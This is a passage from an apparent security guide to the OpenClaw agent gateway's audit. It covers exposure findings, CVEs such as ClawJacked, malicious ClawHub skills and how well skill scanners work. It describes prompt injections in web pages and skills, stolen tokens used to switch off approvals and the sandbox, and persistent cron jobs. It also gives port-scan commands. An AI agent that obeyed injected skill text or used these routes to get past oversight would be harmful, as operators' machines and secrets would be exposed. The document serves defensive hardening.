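| `hooks.path_root` | critical | Webhooks use the path `/`, where they can collide with other requests |
| `hooks.allowed_agent_ids_unrestricted` | warn or critical | The sender can choose any configured agent |
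| `hooks.request_session_key_enabled` | warn or critical | The sender can choose which session the message joins |
| `hooks.request_session_key_prefixes_missing` | warn or critical | The configuration sets no limits on the sender's choice of session |
| `hooks.default_session_key_unset` | warn | Each request gets a new session of its own |

The operator could limit the build service to one agent with few tools and set a fixed session for its messages. An attacker who stole the token could then send text to that agent, but not to the agent that reads the operator's mail. Separate `hooks.installs_` warnings cover hook packages that lack a fixed version or integrity record, or that no longer match their installation record.

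### Remote control of a browser

`browser.control_no_auth` is critical because it means that someone could control the agent's browser without a token or password.

OpenClaw can also control a browser on another machine through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP). `browser.remote_cdp_http` warns that this connection is unencrypted, so someone on the path between the machines could read or alter the traffic. `browser.remote_cdp_private_host` warns that the browser's address is on a private network, which may be what the operator intended. `browser.extension_relay_legacy_auth` warns that the link to OpenClaw's browser extension still accepts an older login method, and `browser.control_invalid_config` reports invalid settings.

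A bug can expose a browser even when the settings look safe. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28395* (2026) describes code that treated 0.0.0.0 as loopback, so the extension's relay could listen on every network interface. A scan from another machine could reveal the relay's open port.

### Repairing the example's network settings

The example's network settings should produce three findings: the short token, the missing origins and, if nobody has configured one, the missing rate limit. The simplest repair is to return the gateway to loopback and replace the token:

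```json5
{
  gateway: {
    bind: "loopback",
    auth: {
      mode: "token",
      token: "<output of openssl rand -hex 32>",
    },
  },
}
```

The operator should replace the old token, because every user of the server may have been able to read it in the configuration file. After restarting the gateway, they should put the new token on the other devices that log in and confirm that the old one no longer works. They can then connect through the SSH tunnel or Tailscale Serve.

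The repair removes all three findings but may add `gateway.trusted_proxies_missing`, a false alarm on a gateway without a reverse proxy.

If the gateway has to stay on the local network, the operator needs to keep the new token, list the web interface's exact origin, set a rate limit and restrict port 18789 to known devices in the firewall. Anyone who can intercept the traffic can still read the token over plain HTTP, so an encrypted connection is preferable.

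### Two attacks on loopback gateways

A loopback bind stops other machines from connecting directly, but a web page open in the operator's browser on the same machine may still be able to try. Browsers normally prevent a page from reading another site's data, but they don't apply this rule to WebSockets, so the server has to check the page's origin itself. According to Luz, in early 2026 a page could try to contact a local gateway from Chrome, Edge and most Firefox setups without any prompt. Safari blocked the attempt from encrypted pages.

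In February 2026, researchers disclosed two separate flaws that used this route, first CVE-2026-25253 and then one that became known as ClawJacked. Bhardwaj's *220,000+ OpenClaw Instances Are Exposed. Here's How to Check Yours* gives ClawJacked the first flaw's CVE number, but the advisories show that the two attacks worked differently, had different requirements and needed different updates to fix.

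| | CVE-2026-25253 | ClawJacked |
|---|---|---|
| Official number | CVE-2026-25253 | CVE-2026-32025 |
| How the attacker obtained a login | By stealing the token from the web interface | By guessing the password |
| Would a long random secret have stopped it? | No | Yes, in practice |
| First fixed version | 2026.1.29 | 2026.2.25 |
| Severity score (CVSS 3.1) | 8.8 | 7.5 |

According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), OpenClaw's web interface accepted a gateway address from a link without checking it. When the operator opened a malicious link, the interface connected to the attacker's server and sent the stored token, which the attacker could then use on the real gateway. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) demonstrated that an attacker could also reach a gateway on loopback through the operator's browser. With the stolen token, the attacker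 could then switch off approval prompts and the sandbox, and run commands on the machine.

A configuration audit couldn't have shown this flaw. Even if a gateway had a loopback bind, a random 64-character token and no critical findings, one click on a link that exploited the flaw would still have leaked the token. The useful check was the version number. Updating fixed the flaw, but an operator who might have opened such a link also had to replace the token.

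ClawJacked required a guess. OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) lists the conditions: the gateway used a password, the operator opened a malicious page, and the password was weak enough to guess. Three weaknesses made the guessing possible:

1. The gateway checked origins only for some types of client, and a page could claim to be another type.
2. Failed passwords from loopback didn't count towards the rate limit.
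3. The gateway approved new devices on loopback without asking the operator.

Luz concludes that a password chosen by a person "does not stand a chance" at 300 guesses per second. OpenClaw's advisory calls the flaw serious but conditional. Both descriptions are fair, because only operators who had chosen a password were at risk, and OpenClaw's setup generates a random token by default. NVD's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) links to the same advisory, which confirms that the flaw has its own CVE number.

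The audit could have detected at most one of the conditions ClawJacked depended on. The December check for short passwords might have led someone to choose a stronger password, but the April code lacked that check and checked rate limits only for gateways reachable beyond loopback. None of the checks could have found the three weaknesses, which were in the gateway's code.

Version 2026.2.25 checks the origin of browser connections, limits their failed logins and no longer approves them silently. Current versions are still more lenient with loopback connections. They delay repeated failed logins from local programs but never lock them out, so that a faulty script can't lock out the operator, and they approve the operator's own local clients without a prompt. A strong secret is therefore worthwhile even on a gateway that no other machine can reach.

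### How many gateways are on the internet

Published counts of exposed gateways range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. Resecurity found "hundreds" around the time Clawdbot was renamed Moltbot. Censys, SecurityScorecard and Bitsight (in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*) soon published much larger counts. A news story, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, then reported a higher figure from SecurityScorecard.

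According to Claw Times, the figure of about 500,000 comes from a VentureBeat interview at the RSAC 2026 security conference. During the interview, Etay Maor of the network security company Cato Networks looked up the current number on Censys and read out "almost half a million". CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) used the same scanner on 31 March and published its query.

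| Date in 2026 | Source | Method | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Page titles containing the names Moltbot or Clawdbot | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Bitsight's own observations | More than 30,000 |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | Page titles | 24,034 |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | The site's icon file | 40,214 |
| February | *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed* | SecurityScorecard's running total | More than 135,000 |
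| Late March | Claw Times | Maor's Censys search | Almost 500,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | Censys search for identified OpenClaw services on four ports | 63,070 |

Part of the spread comes from real growth. Censys' count rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in less than a week. Search methods also contribute, because Censys' January search left out pages with the new OpenClaw name, which would have made its count too low.

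Scanners also count different things. SecurityScorecard reports more than 40,000 matches for the icon file, but only 4,574 distinct addresses with full network data. The same page lists 53,300 exposed instances as correlated with past breaches, more than its total of 40,214 instances. SecurityScorecard updated its figures every 15 minutes, so the page may combine numbers from different times.

The best-supported count for late March is 63,070, because it has an exact date and a repeatable query. Maor's number, from the same scanner at about the same time, is almost eight times as high. The difference is more likely due to a different query or unit of counting than to hundreds of thousands of gateways disappearing within days. An even higher figure, 605,904, comes from a public list described in fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, which also promotes a commercial service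 for securing agents.

The counts of 135,000 and 63,070 come from different scanners, so they can't establish the 53% fall after security warnings that CyberDesserts infers from them. Censys' own counts rose between January and the end of March, although the queries differed.

The *ASTELD* classification, cited earlier for the 500,000 figure, also reports more than 15,000 gateways on which attackers could run code. This matches SecurityScorecard's February estimate of 15,200, which was 35.4% of about 42,900 addresses. Comparing the 15,000 with the 500,000 would make the share of vulnerable gateways look far too small.

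These totals don't measure how many gateways anyone can control. Censys found that most of the instances it saw still required a token. Attackers can still try to get past an exposed login page, and they search for such pages. CyberDesserts reports that 9,993 addresses were probing port 18789 on 31 March, of which the monitoring company GreyNoise classified 3,282 as malicious. Other programs use the same port, so some of those probes may have had different targets.

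### Testing the port from another machine

The plain audit doesn't read firewall rules, router settings or Docker's published ports. The deep audit connects to the gateway, but from the operator's side. To find out what a stranger can reach, the operator has to test from a machine outside the network, such as a laptop on a phone's mobile connection with Tailscale switched off.

ClawKit suggests requesting the gateway's health page. The first command below does this with a five-second timeout. The second, which OpenClaw recommends, scans all TCP ports to find open ones. The operator should run this scan only against their own address.

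```bash
curl -s --max-time 5 http://<public-address>:18789/health
nmap -sT -p 1-65535 <public-address> --open
```

A JSON response from the first command means outsiders can reach the gateway. The login may still be working, because OpenClaw answers basic health requests without a login. To test it, the operator can open the web interface in a private browser window and check that it rejects a wrong token.

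If the first command times out or the machine refuses the connection, outsiders probably can't reach port 18789 at that address. They may still get in another way, such as through a reverse proxy on port 443 or a Funnel address, and each of these needs its own test. The second command can find a gateway on an unusual port. On most servers, it should list only SSH and the reverse proxy's ports. If the machine has a public IPv6 address, the operator should repeat the scan with `nmap -6`, since different firewall rules may apply to that address.

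If the gateway is on a home or office network, a second test from another device on that network shows whether colleagues or guests can connect. If the port accepts the connection even though the configuration contains `bind: "loopback"`, the operator should look for a bind override at startup, a local proxy, or a second gateway that the audit didn't inspect.

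## Checking tools, sandboxing and add-ons

A message that passes the channel and login checks can do only as much harm as the agent's tools allow, so the audit's `security.exposure.` checks assess access and tools together. OpenClaw describes this family as "access policy x potential tool damage". The serious findings appear when access is broad and the tools can do a lot of damage. A public bot that can only chat gives strangers little power, and they get none from a shell that only the operator can reach.

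### Open access combined with tools

The main check in this family is `security.exposure.open_groups_with_runtime_or_fs`. "Runtime" refers to tools that run commands, and "fs" to tools that read or change files. OpenClaw's *fix(security): flag open-group runtime/fs exposure in audit*, the code change that introduced the check, gives these severities:

| Tools the agent has | Open access, sandbox mode `off` or `non-main` | Open access, sandbox mode `all` | Closed access |
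|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | critical | no finding | no finding |
| File tools only | warn | no finding | no finding |
| File tools only, limited to the workspace | no finding | no finding | no finding |

The first version checked only open group policies, but the December catalogue also covers open direct messages. In April, OpenClaw (2026) had automated tests for the critical cell and for two of the cells with no finding.

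The `non-main` mode sandboxes every session except the main one. Group chats have their own sessions, so commands from an open Discord room already run in a container, but the published rule still reports the room as critical. The rule is right for private messages, because by default they join the main session, which runs on the host.

The early code also tested the default settings and every configured agent without determining which ones the open group could reach. The finding's detail lists the risky agents with their tools and sandbox modes, so the operator can compare that list with the inventory.

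Three related checks cover narrower combinations:

| Finding | Severity | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| `security.exposure.open_channels_with_exec` | warn or critical | Shared or public rooms can reach an agent that runs commands |
| `security.exposure.open_groups_with_elevated` | critical | Open access, with elevated tools switched on |
| `security.exposure.open_groups_with_control_plane_tools` | critical | Open access to tools for updates, automation or plugin management |

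In the example installation, Telegram and Discord are open, shell commands are on and the sandbox is off, so the main check should report a critical finding. `open_channels_with_exec` becomes critical if an agent runs commands with `security="full"`, the default on the host. An operator who kept that default should expect five critical findings in total, the upper end of the earlier estimate.

The default tool profile includes every tool. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, the `cron` tool creates scheduled jobs that continue after the original chat ends. A stranger could have the agent schedule a nightly command that would keep running after the channel is closed. If the installation was ever open to strangers while `cron` was available, the operator should check its scheduled jobs.

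The allowlists described earlier clear all these findings, but the agent can still run any command on the server, and a web page that the operator asks it to summarize can contain a prompt injection. The `security.exposure.` checks don't cover prompt injections in web pages. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* advises operators to keep web search, web fetching and the browser off for agents with tools unless those tools are needed.

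Some operators want a room to stay open, for example to answer questions about a hobby project. The remedy in the published code corresponds to these settings:

```json5
{
  agents: { defaults: { sandbox: { mode: "all" } } },
  tools: {
    profile: "messaging",
    fs: { workspaceOnly: true },
  },
}
```

The `messaging` profile alone would clear the main finding because it contains no command or file tools. However, an early version of the documentation lists tools in this profile for reading session history. Without a sandbox, a stranger could ask the agent to use them to retrieve the operator's other conversations. Sandbox mode `all` limits the agent by default to its own session and the ones it started.

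### Settings that look protective

OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* distinguishes two controls that operators often confuse. The sandbox determines where a tool runs, and the tool policy determines whether the agent can use it. Several audit findings concern settings that restrict less than their names suggest.

Consider this sandbox configuration:

```json5
{
  agents: {
    defaults: {
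      sandbox: {
        mode: "off",
        docker: { network: "none" },
      },
    },
  },
}
```

When the mode is `off`, the `docker` line does not cut the agent off from the internet, even though it appears to, because there is no container for it to apply to. Commands run on the host and use the host's network. Leaving out the `mode` line has the same effect, because sandboxing is off by default. The audit reports `sandbox.docker_config_mode_off` as a warning.

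A similar mistake is to set `tools.exec.host` to `sandbox` while the sandbox is off. Earlier releases ran commands on the host in this case, but according to the December catalogue, OpenClaw now refuses to run them. The check IDs still begin with `tools.exec.host_sandbox_no_sandbox_`, so the same warning can mean an exposed host on an old release and a broken tool on a current one.

**Denied file tools.** An operator who wants a read-only agent might deny `write`, `edit` and `apply_patch`. If the agent still has `exec`, it can change a file with a shell command such as `echo "new text" > notes.txt`, because the tool policy matches tool names and does not examine what a command does. The audit reports this combination as `tools.exec.fs_tools_disabled_but_exec_enabled`. To make the agent read-only, the operator can also deny `group:runtime`, which covers all command tools, or enforce the limit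 with a sandbox.

**Denied node commands.** The `gateway.nodes.commands.deny` list matches only exact node command names, so adding `rm -rf` to it doesn't block that deletion command on a connected Mac. The agent can still pass `rm -rf` as text to the node command `system.run`. OpenClaw describes `system.run` as remote code execution on that Mac, so operators who don't need it should deny `system.run` itself. The audit reports ineffective entries as `gateway.nodes.deny_commands_ineffective`.

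**An overridden profile.** The `minimal` tool profile contains only a tool for showing the session's status. An individual agent can have its own profile, which replaces the global one:

```json5
{
  tools: { profile: "minimal" },
  agents: {
    entries: {
      work: { tools: { profile: "full" } },
    },
  },
}
```

The agent called `work` has access to every tool. The audit reports `tools.profile_minimal_overridden`, but only as a warning, because the exception may be deliberate. The warning becomes urgent if a public channel connects to that agent.

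Elevated access can also bypass a working sandbox, because it lets approved senders run commands on the host from a sandboxed session. If the list of those senders contains `"*"`, the audit reports `tools.elevated.allowFrom.<provider>.wildcard` as critical. If the list has more than 25 entries, the audit reports a warning whose identifier ends in `.large`.

What an agent can do depends on so many layers that reading the configuration is an unreliable way to find out. For the agent above, `openclaw sandbox explain --agent work` prints the sandbox mode, workspace access, sandbox tool rules and conditions for elevated access.

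### Container mounts and network modes

A container normally has its own files and network but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, as of May 2026 a Docker sandbox had no network by default and could access only a separate workspace. Operators often loosen these restrictions for practical reasons. For example, the default image lacks Node.js, and installing software in the container requires a network connection, a writable file system and root rights inside it.

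A bind mount makes a folder on the host visible in the container. The entry `/home/user/source:/source:ro` shares a folder as read-only. Without `:ro`, the agent can also change the files.

The critical finding `sandbox.dangerous_bind_mount` covers mounts of system folders, credentials and the Docker socket. The socket is a special file that programs use to control Docker, which usually runs as root. A command in the sandbox could use it to start a second container with the host's whole disk mounted and none of the sandbox's restrictions, and then read or change any file.

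OpenClaw also resolves symbolic links before it accepts a mount, so a link to a blocked folder doesn't get around the rule. But a folder can be risky without being on the blocked list. If the agent can write to a folder of scripts that the operator runs on the host, it can change a script from inside the container, and the change will take effect on the host when the operator next runs that script.

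The other findings about containers include:

| Finding | Severity | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| `sandbox.dangerous_network_mode` | critical | The container shares the network of the host or of another container |
| `sandbox.dangerous_seccomp_profile` | critical | The configuration weakens limits on what programs may request from the kernel |
| `sandbox.dangerous_apparmor_profile` | critical | The configuration weakens AppArmor, a Linux system that restricts programs |
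| `sandbox.bind_mount_non_absolute` | warn | A relative path may lead to an unexpected folder |
| `sandbox.browser_container.non_loopback_publish` | critical | The sandboxed browser's control port is open beyond the host |
| `sandbox.browser_cdp_bridge_unrestricted` | warn | The configuration doesn't limit which addresses may connect to that port |

With the `host` network mode, 127.0.0.1 inside the container is the host's own loopback address, so a command in the sandbox could connect to the gateway on port 18789, or to a database that accepts only local connections. The mode `container:<id>` gives similar access to another container's local services. In May, OpenClaw began blocking both modes, with an override for the second. The audit may therefore flag a setting that OpenClaw would refuse to use, but the operator should still remove it.

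Two warnings, `sandbox.browser_container.hash_label_missing` and `hash_epoch_stale`, mean that a browser container predates the current configuration format. Running `openclaw sandbox recreate --browser --all` replaces it.

The gateway runs outside the sandbox, and so does the plugin code it loads. The sandbox can therefore restrict a command that a malicious plugin gets the agent to run, but it can't restrict the plugin's own code.

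### Running commands without approval

OpenClaw runs host commands without approval by default because it sets `security: "full"` and `ask: "off"`, according to its *Exec approvals*. Critics and the project disagree about whether this default is reasonable.

OpenClaw bases its case on a trust model in which a personal gateway has one trusted operator, who could run the same commands directly. Approvals also protect less than they seem to, because an approved command can change any file that its permissions allow, and approvals do not separate users from one another. OpenClaw recommends sandboxing and host isolation where the operator needs a strong boundary. With approvals on, an overnight job could also stop at its first unfamiliar command, because the usual fallback is to refuse if nobody answers the prompt.

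The cybersecurity company Trend Micro criticises OpenClaw for letting users grant it any permission without enforced security checks, and concludes that it is unsuitable for casual use. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, warns that prompt injection, malicious skills and the model's own errors can lead to unintended operations on the host.

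The trusted-operator argument is only a partial answer to this objection because it applies to the person who sends the messages, while the agent also reads web pages, emails and skills that other people wrote. The default is defensible on a spare machine that has its own accounts and holds little of value, but it is much harder to defend when the agent reads incoming mail on a laptop that holds the operator's personal files.

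The audit reports `tools.exec.security_full_configured`, as a warning or a critical finding, if the operator has explicitly chosen full access or set `ask` to `off`. An installation that keeps the defaults runs commands in the same way but may not produce the finding, so the absence of the finding does not mean that commands are restricted.

Current releases combine the two settings in `tools.exec.mode`:

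| Mode | What happens when the agent wants to run a command on the host |
|---|---|
| `deny` | OpenClaw blocks it |
| `allowlist` | OpenClaw runs it only if it is on the allowlist |
| `ask` | OpenClaw runs listed commands and asks about the rest |
| `auto` | OpenClaw runs listed commands, and an automatic reviewer allows, refuses or passes on the rest |
| `full` | OpenClaw runs it |

The command `openclaw exec-policy preset cautious` switches to an allowlist with prompts for everything else. The operator has to stop the gateway before running this command. The machine that runs the agent's commands stores a second policy, which can be stricter than the configuration. `openclaw approvals get` shows the combined result.

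If an allowlist contains `python3`, the agent can use `python3 -c` to run its own code, which can do almost anything. The audit reports this as `tools.exec.allowlist_interpreter_without_strict_inline_eval`. Turning on `tools.exec.strictInlineEval` makes such commands require separate approval. An operator can also restrict the entry to `python3 safe.py`, but that rule checks the script's name rather than its contents, so an agent that can write files could change the script before running it.

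The remaining `tools.exec.` warnings mostly concern programs that run without a prompt. `auto_allow_skills_enabled` means OpenClaw trusts the programs that skills use. Several `safe_bins` checks cover `safeBins`, a list meant for simple text-filtering programs. They warn if the list includes an interpreter or another program that can do much more, or if OpenClaw trusts programs in a folder that others can change.

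### Where plugins and skills came from

Installing a plugin means trusting its author with everything the gateway can reach. The plain audit checks the records of what is installed:

| Finding | Severity | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| `plugins.extensions_no_allowlist` | warn | No explicit list limits which plugins may load |
| `plugins.allow_phantom_entries` | warn | The list permits a plugin that isn't installed |
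| `plugins.installs_unpinned_npm_specs` | warn | The installation record doesn't fix an exact version |
| `plugins.installs_missing_integrity` | warn | The record has no integrity data for the package |
| `plugins.installs_version_drift` | warn | The installed version differs from the record |
| `plugins.tools_reachable_permissive_policy` | warn | Agents with loose tool policies can use a plugin's tools |
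| `skills.workspace.symlink_escape` | warn | A skill in the workspace is a link to a file elsewhere |

A phantom entry is a risk because someone could later install a different plugin under the approved name. The operator should delete entries for plugins they no longer use.

Most plugins come from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Suppose an operator installs a weather plugin with the version range `^1.2.0`, which accepts 1.2.0 and later versions below 2.0.0. If an attacker takes over the author's account and publishes 1.2.1, the next installation may fetch it. Pinning the plugin to exactly `1.2.0` prevents that.

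An integrity record contains a cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from the package's contents. If someone replaces the contents without changing the version number, the hash no longer matches. Neither measure helps if version 1.2.0 was malicious from the start, because the operator would then have an exact copy of the malicious code.

### What the deep audit's code scan covers

The deep audit reports suspicious code in add-ons as `plugins.code_safety` or `skills.code_safety`, with severity `warn` or `critical`. OpenClaw documents these limits as of December 2026:

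| Limit | Value |
|---|---|
| Source files per plugin or skill | 500 |
| Size of each file | 1 MiB (about a million characters) |
| Directory entries visited | 100,000 |

The scan starts with the files a plugin declares as its entry points, so it should cover the code that loads first. If it reaches its limit on files or directory entries, the report includes a warning ending in `.scan_truncated`. This warning doesn't mean the scan found anything dangerous, but the operator should examine the remaining files by hand.

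An attacker could exploit these limits to evade the scan. If a malicious file were padded to more than 1 MiB, the scan would skip it. Directory entries count towards the limit even if the scan excludes them, so a package with a huge number of irrelevant files can use it up.

Some findings concern a plugin's structure. `plugins.code_safety.entry_escape` is a critical finding that the plugin's starting file is outside the plugin's folder. `entry_path` is a warning that the file is in a hidden folder or among third-party packages. `scan_failed` means the scan couldn't finish, for example because a file changed while the audit was reading it. The operator should then rerun the scan before drawing conclusions.

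A skill can do harm without any suspicious code, because the agent uses its own tools to follow the ordinary-language instructions in the skill's main file, `SKILL.md`. *ASTELD* points out that such an attack can consist entirely of prose, which a search for dangerous code would miss.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

In early 2026, attackers targeted ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry of skills, in a large campaign that researchers named ClawHavoc. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing a skill required only a `SKILL.md` file and an account more than a week old. The attackers copied the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts and ratings. Their skills installed programs that stole passwords, API keys, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets on macOS and Windows.

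*ASTELD* describes skills that used fake error messages telling the user to paste an encoded command into a terminal. The command then installed Atomic Stealer, a password stealer. Other attacks worked through the agent. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, reports that 91% of the malicious skills also contained prompt injections.

The counts grew as more researchers looked:

| Count in 2026 | Malicious skills | Skills examined | Share |
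|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security's first audit | 341 | 2,857 | 12% |
| A later, wider scan | More than 824 | More than 10,700 | About 8% |
| Later total for the campaign | 1,184 | Not given | Unknown |

*ASTELD* credits the second count to the security company Bitdefender. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) credits the figure of 824 to an update by Koi. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* traces the 1,184 skills to twelve accounts, one of which published 677. The shares therefore reflect how active a few attackers were at the time and are a poor guide to the risk of a skill installed today.

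Another common figure, 26.1%, is the share of skills with at least one vulnerability in an audit of 31,132 skills described in *SkillProbe* (2026). A vulnerable skill isn't necessarily malicious, since an honest author may have handled a password carelessly. Skills with scripts were about twice as likely to have a vulnerability as those without.

By 31 May, ClawHub's own automated review had rated 206 of 67,453 skills (0.3%) as malicious and 25,504 (38%) as suspicious. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA, published these verdicts but warn against using them to estimate how common malicious skills are. A language model produced the verdicts, and the published labels include no human judgments.

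### How well skill scanners work

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on the same 67,453 skills. VirusTotal combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines, a static scanner searches for risky patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector analyses a skill's instructions and declared abilities. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases, and 81.9% of the flagged skills had a flag from just one scanner.

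The scanners look for different things. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's reviewer judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. SkillSpector flagged 75% of the skills judged suspicious. These figures are not detection rates, because the reviewer sees the scanners' results before giving its verdict, but they show that a clean result from one scanner leaves other kinds of risk unexamined.

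*After the Party* (2026) found similar disagreement on 23,702 of 61,990 listings. On a reference set built from a pool of 276 cases, a scanner based on a language model caught an estimated 61% of the cases that deserved a flag, the highest share of the three scanners.

Other studies started with skills already labelled as malicious or harmless. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) used 80 malicious skills and 60 harmless ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested scanners on a much larger benchmark. *SkillGate* (2026) ran its own detector and several competing detectors on 1,500 harmless files.

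| Study | Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco Skill Scanner | 91% | 55% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | YARA, a pattern-matching tool | 91% | 82% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 33% | 28% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench*, random test set | Cisco Skill Scanner | 6.5% | 0.4% |
| *SkillGate* | ClawVet | – | 50.4% |
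| *SkillGate* | SkillScanner | – | 17.4% |
| *SkillGate* | SkillGate | 76.9% | 1.1% |

Cisco's scanner caught 91% of the malicious skills in one study and 6.5% in another. *The Devil Wears Markdown* classified a skill as malicious after a single alert, which catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The two studies also tested different skills. An advertised detection rate therefore means little unless you know the alert threshold and the test set.

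Adding a language model to a skill scanner doesn't reliably help. When *The Devil Wears Markdown* connected a small local model to Cisco's scanner, the scanner caught fewer malicious skills (85%) and flagged more harmless ones (67%). In *SkillSentry* (2026), scanners that relied on language models or agents flagged 43% to 54% of harmless skills on one benchmark. Many useful skills need broad powers, which can make them look dangerous.

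*SkillSentry*'s own method runs the skill in a simulated environment to test whether a harmful effect disappears when the skill is disabled, and whether the advertised task needs that effect. *SkillSentry* reports much better results for this method, as *SkillGate* does for its detector, but in both cases the developers tested their own tool.

False alarms matter more when malicious skills are rare. If 100 of 10,000 skills are malicious, a scanner with a 91% detection rate and a 55% false-alarm rate would flag 91 of them along with 5,445 harmless skills, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct. With the rates from *MaliciousSkillBench*, the scanner would raise only about 40 false alarms but miss more than 90 of the 100 malicious skills.

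These figures are for other scanners and do not give an error rate for the deep audit, but they are still a reason to treat a clean code scan as weak evidence. A better protection is to install few skills, read each `SKILL.md` and reject any skill that asks the user to paste a command they don't understand. Operators can first try an unfamiliar skill in a sandbox that has no real credentials.

### The check on small models

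OpenClaw says that `models.small_params` warns when a model with up to 300 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, has web or browser tools and no sandbox. According to the project, smaller and cheaper models are more likely to follow an attacker's instructions. The catalogue lists the finding as critical or `info`, depending on the configuration.

The April code infers a model's size from its ID or name. A name such as `llama-3.1-8b` contains the size, but many commercial model names do not. The check could also miss a small model that the operator has renamed `my-assistant`.

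*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested injections embedded in web pages. They succeeded 4.2% of the time against small models, 1.2% against large ones, and 0.6% against both medium-sized and closed-source ones. However, according to the study, some models resisted only because they failed to produce a usable answer.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found a wider gap with injections in technical documents. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters followed the attack in 84% to 90% of cases, compared with 56% for GPT-4o and 11% for Claude Sonnet 5. But the models also differ in age, developer and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

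In studies that compare open models of known sizes, however, larger models did not consistently resist attacks better. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026), on safety notices for pilots, tested seven models from 8 to 120 billion parameters. The attacks succeeded between 53% and 64% of the time, with no trend by size. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), the success rate was 47% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 42.5% for one twice as large, but only 27% for a Llama model with 8 billion.

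A larger model can be more vulnerable to injection. *RIPA* (2026) attacked models that control robots. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters followed every injection. One with 8 billion resisted direct orders to ignore its instructions, but two other types of attack succeeded against it every time.

A large public competition helps reconcile these results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found that a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability. Ability may still matter within a family. Among Anthropic's models, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, the most capable, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the least capable. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more capable and more resistant than Nova 1 Premier.

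The evidence supports caution with small open models, but not a dividing line at 300 billion parameters. The open models whose sizes are given above have 7 to 120 billion parameters, so the audit would treat them all as small. The models that resisted best came from developers who don't publish sizes, and training is a more likely explanation for their resistance than parameter count.

An operator who gets this finding should turn on the sandbox or remove the web tools, because either step limits the damage whichever model is in use. Switching to a larger model might clear the finding without making the agent harder to manipulate. Published injection tests of the exact model are a better basis for choosing one than size.

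## Repairing, accepting and re-checking findings

An operator can let `--fix` repair a finding, change the settings by hand, or accept the finding and record why. OpenClaw's December catalogue marks only 15 of its 123 rows as automatically fixable, and all 15 concern file permissions. `--fix` also closes open group policies, which are not among those 15 rows.

### What `--fix` changes and leaves alone

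| Area | What `--fix` does | What remains for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Sets directories to 700 and files to 600, including the configuration and its included files, credentials, login profiles and session records | Copies elsewhere, and secrets that someone has already read |
| Groups | Changes `open` to `allowlist` on common channels, including for individual accounts | DM policies, and the lists of permitted groups and people |
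| Secrets | Nothing | Replacing tokens, passwords and API keys |
| Network | Nothing | Bind, login method and remote access |
| Tools | Nothing | Restricting tools such as `exec`, `cron` and `gateway` |
| Add-ons | Nothing | Removing or updating plugins and skills |

On Windows, the command resets access lists instead of setting modes. According to *Security audit command reference*, in early 2026 the group repair covered seven channels (Telegram, WhatsApp, Discord, Signal, iMessage, Slack and Microsoft Teams) and `--fix` skipped symbolic links. An operator whose configuration file is a symbolic link therefore has to set the target's permissions by hand.

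In older releases, `--fix` also restored log redaction by changing `logging.redactSensitive` from `off` to `tools`, which keeps secrets out of the logged summaries of tool calls. OpenClaw's newest documentation no longer lists this repair, so on a current release the operator should check a few recent log lines for tokens.

Two kinds of file need a manual check even after a successful repair:

- **The gateway log.** The catalogue marks a readable log file as automatically fixable, but OpenClaw's description of `--fix` doesn't name the log among the files it tightens.
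- **Credentials in subfolders.** The documented pattern, `credentials/*.json`, matches only files directly inside the `credentials` folder. it-huset's *Security Audit Example* (2026), which publishes a real report from version 2026.2.3-1, describes WhatsApp session files two folders further down with mode 644. The audit's summary showed no critical findings and one unrelated warning.

A repair can also be partial. In early releases, if the configuration file had a syntax error, `--fix` tightened the file's permissions but could not change the group policies in it.

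### The example installation before and after repair

The table shows the example server's results through both stages of repair. In this example, the operator kept the default of running shell commands without approval and set no limit on failed logins. As before, the results follow from OpenClaw's published rules, not from an actual run.

| Finding | Before | After `--fix` | After manual repair |
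|---|---|---|---|
| `fs.config.perms_writable` | critical | – | – |
| `fs.state_dir.perms_readable` | warn | – | – |
| `channels.telegram.dm.open` | critical | critical | – |
| `security.exposure.open_channels_with_exec` | critical | critical | – |
| `security.exposure.open_groups_with_runtime_or_fs` | critical | critical | – |
| `gateway.control_ui.allowed_origins_required` | critical | critical | – |
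| `channels.telegram.dm.scope_main_multiuser` | warn | warn | – |
| `gateway.token_too_short` | warn | warn | – |
| `gateway.auth_no_rate_limit` | warn | warn | – |
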